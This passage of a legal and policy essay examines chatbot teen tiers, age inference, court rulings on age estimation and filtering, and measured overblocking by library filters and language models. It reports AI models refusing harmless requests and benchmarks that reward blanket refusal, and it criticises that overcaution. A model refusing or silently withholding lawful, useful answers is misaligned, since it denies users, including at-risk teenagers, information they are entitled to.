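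No single threshold suits all these requests. If the company restricted everyone at least 10 percent likely to be a minor, it would withhold the battle scene from people who are 85 percent likely to be adults. If it raised the threshold to 80 percent, it would provide erotic roleplay to people who are 70 percent likely to be minors. OpenAI's help page describes only two age categories, with teen protections for every account in the younger one, so OpenAI in effect uses one threshold for most of its restrictions.

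Two or three thresholds would avoid the worst mistakes of a single threshold without making the product much harder to understand. A single threshold has the advantage that parents and users can tell which version an account has. The difficulty of measuring *M* or *A* precisely also favors a single threshold, but a company doesn't need exact figures to see that erotic roleplay and a battle scene call for different treatment.

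The formula can also be used to assess OpenAI's default of treating users as under 18 when their age is in doubt. If a company knows nothing about a user, its best estimate of *p* is the share of minors among similar users. If that share is 10 percent, restricting the user makes sense only for content where *M* is more than nine times *A*. If it is 3 percent, *M* has to be more than 32 times *A*. The default is therefore reasonable for some content, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify it for everything on the list.

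*M* also varies with the minor's age. An explicit scene meant for adults usually does less harm to a 17-year-old than to a 10-year-old. Many face-estimation errors involve people close to 18, so these errors may do less harm than the same number of errors about young children. *A* varies too, because an easy appeal reduces the harm to an adult who will use it but does little for one who won't send a selfie.

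### Inference compared with showing proof

If the chatbot in the example required every user to show a proof of age that the Supreme Court approved in *Paxton*, such as a government ID, all 900,000 adults would have to show one. With age inference, 855,000 of them would not have to prove their age. That is a large advantage, especially for people who have no documents or don't want to connect their names to their questions.

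The other 45,000 adults may be worse off in one respect than adults in Texas, who know they must prove their age and can see the material once they do. An adult whom a classifier flags loses some answers because her habits resemble a teenager's, even though she has not refused any request for proof. She gets them back only if she notices the restriction and is willing to prove her age.

Behavioral prediction also requires a company to analyze everyone's activity, including that of the 855,000 adults it never restricts. This monitoring may last as long as the account, while a document check can take only minutes. Lueks and colleagues warn that prediction probably improves with more data, which gives companies a reason to collect more and push people into opening accounts. A chatbot company already has its users' conversations, so prediction may not require them to disclose anything new. But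 it does use those conversations for a new purpose, and people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and other things they would not want a company to analyze.

Lueks and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which only 16 percent of adults were comfortable with technology that tracks their activity to guess their age. About 38 percent were comfortable sharing a face scan or voice print, and two-thirds were comfortable showing an identity card. These answers may not predict behavior, since people who object to tracking in surveys often accept it for advertising, and many who favor age checks don't want to show their own documents. Respondents were most comfortable with tokens that confirm a person's age without revealing anything else. Letting misclassified adults appeal with such a token would help those who don't want to send a selfie to Persona.

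*Paxton* doesn't settle whether a state may require age prediction based on users' behavior. A state could argue that prediction is milder because fewer adults have to prove their age. A challenger could answer that checking a document once is very different from analyzing years of private conversations.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on age estimation

Under California's 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, online businesses that children are likely to use must estimate how old their young users are, and be more certain the riskier their data practices are, or give every user the privacy protections meant for children. Trial judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole law. She applied strict scrutiny to the age-estimation duty and found that it would force businesses to collect private information.

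On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order blocking the age-estimation duty in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, which is separate from the case about California's limits on addictive feeds. Judge Milan Smith wrote that, on the existing record, the court could not say the duty violated the First Amendment at all. The provision does not mention restricting content, and a business can avoid estimating ages by protecting everyone's privacy. California had also offered evidence, which the district court had not properly considered, of estimation methods that need no additional data.

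NetChoice relied on *Paxton*, but Smith replied that the decision did not address the burden of age estimation in general, especially where users can see the content without having their age estimated. He also faulted NetChoice for not showing, as a facial challenge requires, how the duty would work across the full range of businesses it covers.

Smith did not hold that the duty was constitutional. He left open whether the phrase "data management practices" brings in a list of factors that includes harmful content. If it does, NetChoice may have a reasonable argument that the First Amendment applies. He sent that question back to Freeman.

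The ruling also left other parts of the law blocked. The court found the law's restrictions on using children's data and on manipulative design too vague, partly because a company could not tell what would be "materially detrimental" to a child. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that California had agreed to pause enforcement during NetChoice's earlier challenge, so the law might remain unenforced for some time.

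*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* gives little support to a law that would require companies to estimate ages in order to restrict a chatbot's answers. Such a law would limit content directly. Adults lose very little if a company avoids estimating ages by giving everyone a child's privacy settings, but if it gives everyone a child's answers, adults can get only what is fit for children, a result the Supreme Court rejected in *Butler*.

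## How much lawful speech does a teen tier block?

More accurate age estimates would reduce the number of adults placed in a teen tier by mistake, but they wouldn't help a 15-year-old who needs an answer the chatbot refuses to give.

Everything a teen tier withholds is a loss to an adult misclassified as a minor, because the company has already decided that adults may have it. For minors, some of it is no loss. A state would struggle to defend a law that kept starvation diets from 15-year-olds, so a chatbot that refuses to write one is blocking lawful speech, but few people would call the refusal a mistake. The worrying refusals are those that withhold something a minor has good reason to want.

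Those refusals often happen because a reasonable question looks like a dangerous one. A 14-year-old who asks whether what her uncle did counts as abuse may have to describe a sexual act involving a child. A boy whose friend has swallowed a handful of painkillers needs to know how many are dangerous, but someone planning an overdose might ask the same question. A girl who asks how other people knew they were gay can set off a filter for sexual content, even though her question isn't sexual.

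In the million-user example from the discussion of age inference, the teen tier held 45,000 adults and 90,000 minors. Suppose each makes ten requests a month on restricted subjects and the chatbot refuses three. The adults lose 135,000 answers a month. If one in three of the minors' refusals is wrong, the minors lose 90,000 answers they should have received. These figures are invented, but they show that the minors' loss can be comparable to the adults'.

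### Filters in public libraries

US libraries faced both losses when they connected to the internet. The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) of 2000 denied federal internet subsidies to public libraries that did not install filters. The filters had to block obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images harmful to minors when a minor was using the computer.

In practice the filters blocked much more. The trial court found that they blocked thousands of innocuous pages, on subjects including churches, politics, health and careers. The software classified pages by their text, although the law covered only images. Vendors also kept their lists of blocked sites secret, so librarians didn't really know what they were blocking.

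In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), six justices voted to uphold CIPA, but no opinion won five votes. The justices disagreed about how much it mattered that an adult could ask a librarian to turn off the filter.

Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, reasoned mainly that a library that filters the internet is choosing its collection, as it does when it declines to buy pornographic magazines, and that courts should not apply heightened scrutiny to that choice. He only assumed that wrongful blocking might raise a constitutional problem, and wrote that if it did, the ease of having the filter disabled solved it.

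Justices Kennedy and Breyer, who supplied the other two votes, relied much more on the off switch. Kennedy wrote that if a librarian will unblock material for an adult "without significant delay, there is little to this case", though an adult who met a serious obstacle at a particular library could still sue. Breyer compared the request to asking for a book from closed stacks and considered the burden small enough to be proportionate.

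Justice Souter, joined in dissent by Justice Ginsburg, said he would not have dissented if adults could get an unblocked terminal just by asking. He did not believe CIPA guaranteed this, because it said only that a library "may" disable the filter for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes", and the trial court had said that unblocking could take days. Justice Stevens, also dissenting, thought that even letting adults have the filter turned off was not enough, because people don't know what a filter is hiding, so they don't know when to ask. He compared filtering to keeping part of a library's collection in unmarked, locked rooms.

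Judging by these opinions, at least five justices would probably have had concerns about a filter that adults could not switch off. The *Cato Supreme Court Review* (2003), from a libertarian think tank, similarly concluded that a majority seemed to think libraries may have to disable filters for adults on request.

The government's lawyer in the case told the justices that a library user would not have to explain a request. To appeal, an adult in ChatGPT's teen tier has to submit a selfie or an identity document, which is a heavier burden, although she has to do it only once.

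A librarian could permanently unblock a harmless site for everyone, including a child who had asked for it, but a 16-year-old whom a chatbot wrongly refuses usually has nobody to ask. Stevens's objection is also stronger for chatbots, because a library filter at least displayed a notice when it blocked a site, while a chatbot can leave something out of an answer without telling the user.

### Texas orders a filter for minors

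CIPA attached a condition to federal money, whereas Texas's HB 18, which took effect in September 2024, orders private companies to filter what minors see, in text as well as images. It comes closest of these American laws to a government-ordered teen tier because it combines an age cutoff of 18, a way to identify minors and a list of subjects to withhold from them.

Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2023), a company must have a strategy to keep "known minors" from seeing sexual material that is harmful to minors. The strategy must also cover content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" any of the following:

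- suicide, self-harm or eating disorders
- substance abuse
- stalking, bullying or harassment
- grooming, trafficking, child pornography or other sexual exploitation or abuse

The company must keep a list of material to block, enforce it with filtering software, and share digital fingerprints of known harmful files to catch copies. It must also keep a database of the misspellings and hashtags people use to evade filters. Human reviewers must check that the filter works. The company must publish a description of the categories it filters and, subject to a trade-secret exception, show its code to independent researchers.

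Under HB 18, users become known minors if they register an age under 18 or if a parent tells the company their age. Companies don't have to guess users' ages, so the law should restrict few adults, and nearly all the lawful speech at stake is speech to minors. A child who lies about her age escapes the filter until a parent reports her real age. Parents can relax the law's limits on purchases, data and targeted advertising, but it doesn't let them switch off the filter. New York's law in *Ginsberg*, by contrast, let parents buy the magazines for their children.

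HB 18 applies to services where users interact socially, have profiles and post content that others can see, so it does not cover a standalone chatbot. It might cover a chatbot built into a social network, since the filtering duty extends to whatever a minor encounters while using the service.

### The injunctions and the appeal

Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas blocked the filtering duty twice. He granted the first injunction on August 30, 2024, to two trade groups, CCIA and NetChoice. He granted the second on February 7, 2025, to a student group, a 16-year-old, an advertising agency and Brandon Closson, who posts about living with bipolar disorder.

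In *CCIA v. Paxton* (2024), Judge Pitman applied strict scrutiny because the Texas law singles out subjects to block. He accepted that Texas has a compelling interest in keeping minors from content that facilitates sexual abuse. But "promoting" substance abuse could include arguing for looser drug laws, and "promoting" suicide could include defending physician-assisted death. He saw no compelling interest in hiding those arguments from teenagers. Under the law, a teenager could read the philosopher Peter Singer's case for assisted suicide on Google Books but might not be able to watch his lectures on YouTube. Texas also had not shown that helping parents supervise their children would fail.

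Pitman also found the filtering duty too vague, and asked whether *Othello* glorifies suicide. Texas seems unlikely to sue over Shakespeare. His better point was that a company will tend to read an undefined word broadly when it has to sort billions of posts and faces penalties for blocking too little.

On July 24, 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel ruled that the individual challengers lacked standing, meaning a concrete enough injury to sue. The panel doubted they had shown that companies would hide lawful posts from minors. A YouTube executive had said that the company "may need" to hide everything that mentions self-harm from known minors, but Judge Dana Douglas wrote for the majority that this did not show what YouTube was likely to do. One challenger, Closson, had used a video of a gorilla drinking beer to warn people with bipolar disorder against a last binge before getting sober. Douglas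 thought his posts plainly offered help, so companies were unlikely to treat them as promoting substance abuse.

Douglas read the posts as a careful person would, and an automated filter may classify them differently. But she was right that a prediction of overblocking is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the challengers had no measurements.

The panel still voted two to one to keep the filtering duty blocked in the trade groups' case. Douglas reasoned that a duty to monitor and filter posts treats a service as the publisher of other people's words, which Section 230 forbids. She concluded that federal law therefore overrode the duty, and she did not decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

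| HB 18 provision | Judge Pitman | July 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Filter harmful content for known minors | Blocked in both cases | Kept blocked for the trade groups under Section 230 |
| Check ages on sites where over a third of the material is obscene or harmful to minors | Blocked in 2025 | Lifted the block because of *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* |
| No targeted ads to known minors without a parent's consent | Blocked in 2025 | Lifted the block for lack of standing |
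| Reasonable efforts to stop ads aimed at minors for things they may not lawfully buy or do | Blocked in 2025 | Lifted the block for lack of standing |
| Register every account holder's age | Left in force | Not at issue |
| Limits on minors' data and purchases, and supervision tools for parents | Left in force | Not at issue |

Judge James Ho dissented on the filtering duty, arguing that a company's selection of what a child sees is the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. He also read the law as requiring only reasonable steps, and pointed out that parents who sue can get a court order but not damages. Both limits would weaken a company's reason to overblock, although the attorney general can also enforce the law. Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, warns that Ho's approach would undermine platforms' Section 230 protection.

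On October 28, 2026, three months after the panel's ruling, the full Fifth Circuit vacated it and ordered a new hearing, without setting a date. Pitman's injunctions presumably remain in force until then, although the order doesn't mention them.

Even if the full court agrees with Douglas about Section 230, its ruling would probably not help a company challenging a similar law on chatbots, because a chatbot generates its own answers. The court hearing that challenge would have to address the First Amendment question that the panel avoided. Pitman's opinion is therefore a better guide to such a case, if the court treats a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

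### What stricter filtering buys

Richardson, Resnick and colleagues (2002) measured overblocking of health information in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They imitated teenagers' web searches on 24 health topics and 6 pornographic ones and sorted the results by hand, which gave them 2,467 health sites and 516 pornographic ones. They then tested seven filtering products, six of them common in schools and libraries, at different levels of strictness.

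At the loosest settings, the products blocked an average of 1.4 percent of the health sites and 87 percent of the pornographic ones. At medium settings they blocked 5 percent and 90 percent, and at the strictest settings 24 percent and 91 percent. The strictest settings therefore blocked about 17 times as many health sites as the loosest, but only slightly more pornographic ones. The blocking of health sites was also concentrated in the subjects teenagers may find hardest to raise with an adult. Even the loosest settings blocked about a tenth of the health sites that came up in some searches related to sexuality.

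The cost of strictness also depends on how many questions are harmless to begin with. Suppose teenagers send a chatbot 10,000 questions about drugs, and it ought to answer 9,500 of them. If it made mistakes at the same rates as those filters, the results would be:

| Setting | Good questions refused (of 9,500) | Harmful requests refused (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 133 | 435 |
| Medium | 475 | 450 |
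| Strict | 2,280 | 455 |

Moving from loose to medium rules refuses about 23 more good questions for each extra harmful request it stops. For the move from medium to strict, the figure is 361. Moving to strict rules makes sense only if one harmful answer does more than 361 times as much damage as one wrongful refusal.

### What tests of chatbots count

A language model can use the rest of a conversation to work out what a question means, which the filters of 2002 could not do. Its errors should therefore be less skewed toward blocking lawful speech, but models still refuse harmless requests.

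*XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2024) contains 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions with Meta's original safety instructions and 14 percent without them. Although the model is long out of date, the comparison is still relevant because a teen tier also works partly by adding cautious instructions.

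In *OR-Bench*, Cui and colleagues (2025) generated 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't, and tested 32 models. Models that refused more of the truly toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a correlation of nearly 0.9. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts is therefore poor evidence of good judgment. The correlation doesn't prove that safety requires overblocking, since a better model can improve on both.

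Neither test asked questions as a teenager would. Tests of child safety do, but the main ones count only one kind of error:

- *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) has 299 prompts that a chatbot for children should refuse, on subjects such as sex, self-harm and drugs. It scores how often the model refuses.
- *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and colleagues, 2025) has 200 adversarial prompts, divided between ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. It grades how well the model refuses, so it notices a cold or careless refusal, but not a refusal of a good question.
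- *SproutBench* (Xing and colleagues, 2025) has 1,283 adversarial prompts for three age groups, and covers risks such as emotional dependence. It looks at more than refusal, but it too has no set of harmless questions on which to count wrongful ones.

A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on *MinorBench*. If companies compete on such scores, they will have an incentive to overblock and no reason to check for it.

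A better test would send the same questions from a teen account and an adult account. Clinicians, teachers and teenagers could decide beforehand which questions the chatbot should answer fully, which it should answer with care and which it should refuse. The company would then publish two error rates for each subject, one for questions the chatbot wrongly refused and one for questions it wrongly answered, because a low overall rate can hide a high one for questions about abuse or sexual orientation. The company should count evasive answers as well as refusals. No company appears to have published such figures for its teen tier, so nobody outside the companies can say how much useful speech these tiers block.

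### Reducing the loss

The easiest remedy is to write narrower categories. "Facilitates suicide" is much easier to apply than "glorifies suicide", especially if the rule defines facilitating as giving a method or helping someone to carry it out. A narrower rule will miss some harmful answers, such as a story that makes a suicide seem admirable without describing how it happened. The company must then judge whether those answers do enough harm to justify a second rule.

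Companies could also divide the teen years. OpenAI puts 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds in the same tier, yet in most US states a 16-year-old can legally consent to sex, and many 17-year-olds will soon live away from home. A looser band for 16- and 17-year-olds would give them franker answers about sex, alcohol and drugs. But software can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, so a company would have to rely on stated or verified ages and accept more mistakes at the new boundary. Most of those mistakes would matter little if the two bands differed only in detail.

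A library filter must either show a page or block it, but a chatbot can answer the safe part of a question. If a 15-year-old asks whether Ecstasy is dangerous with her antidepressant, the chatbot can explain the risk, describe the warning signs and tell her when to call for emergency help, without advising her on how to get high. Such answers are harder to write and check than refusals, and some will turn into lectures that teenagers ignore. A user can also extract harmful details by asking several innocent-looking questions in a row. Even so, partial answers probably preserve the most useful speech, because many of the questions that filters block have a safe answer.

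When the chatbot withholds something, it should say so and explain why. A short notice that teen settings limited the answer would meet Stevens's objection about locked rooms. A misclassified adult would also learn from it that she has something to appeal. The notice gives a hint to users trying to get around the limits, but they can usually tell when a chatbot has refused them. The timing of the notice matters more, because a teenager who has just said she wants to die should receive help before a message about account settings.

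Minors need a quick appeal as much as adults do. An adult can prove her age, but a minor needs a way to challenge a particular refusal, just as she could have asked a librarian to unblock a site. She might press a button and add a sentence about why she is asking, and a second model could reconsider within seconds. Some teenagers would lie about their reasons, so the company should not let an appeal unlock the most dangerous material. The company could learn from the other appeals, because if the second model often reverses the first on a subject, the rule for that subject is probably bad.

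Lawmakers could reduce the amount of lawful speech adults lose by restricting only accounts that a parent has marked as a child's. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a think-tank report, recommends building such a flag into phone and computer operating systems and opposes age checks for all users. Few adults would end up in the teen tier by mistake. But the flag is optional, so a 13-year-old whose parents never set it would get the adult version.

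Ambrose also prefers parental controls to legal restrictions on content, because families differ. Parental controls work well for gore or swearing, but badly for a boy who wants to know whether he is gay and whose parents would punish him for asking, or for a girl whose father is abusing her. Companies should keep basic information about sexual orientation and abuse available whatever a parent chooses.

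### When overblocking is an acceptable price

A company can fairly reply that some wrongful refusals are acceptable if one harmful answer could lead to a death. The *JAMA* figures support this reply for the gravest harms. If giving someone a detailed suicide method is 1,000 times as harmful as wrongly withholding it, even the strict setting is worthwhile. The people wrongly refused would mostly be writers, students and the curious, who can do without the details.

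The reply holds for few subjects. The harm must be severe and hard to reverse, the chatbot's answer must make it more likely, and a mistaken refusal must do little damage to the person refused. Instructions for self-harm, advice on hiding an eating disorder from a doctor, and sexual roleplay with a user who is probably a child all meet these conditions. A company can draw rules on these subjects broadly and accept that it will sometimes refuse a novelist.

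A state can't make the same argument as easily. In his library dissent, Stevens relied on the principle that a government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Under strict scrutiny, Texas might be able to defend a filter that blocks suicide instructions, but not one that also blocks arguments about assisted dying.

Graphic battle scenes and arguments for legalizing drugs fail the test because the harm is too slight or too uncertain. Information about sexual orientation fails because there is no harm to prevent. Questions about abuse, overdoses and suicidal feelings concern serious subjects, but they also fail because the teenagers most likely to ask are the ones in danger, and wrongly refusing to answer them can cause the harm the filter is meant to prevent.
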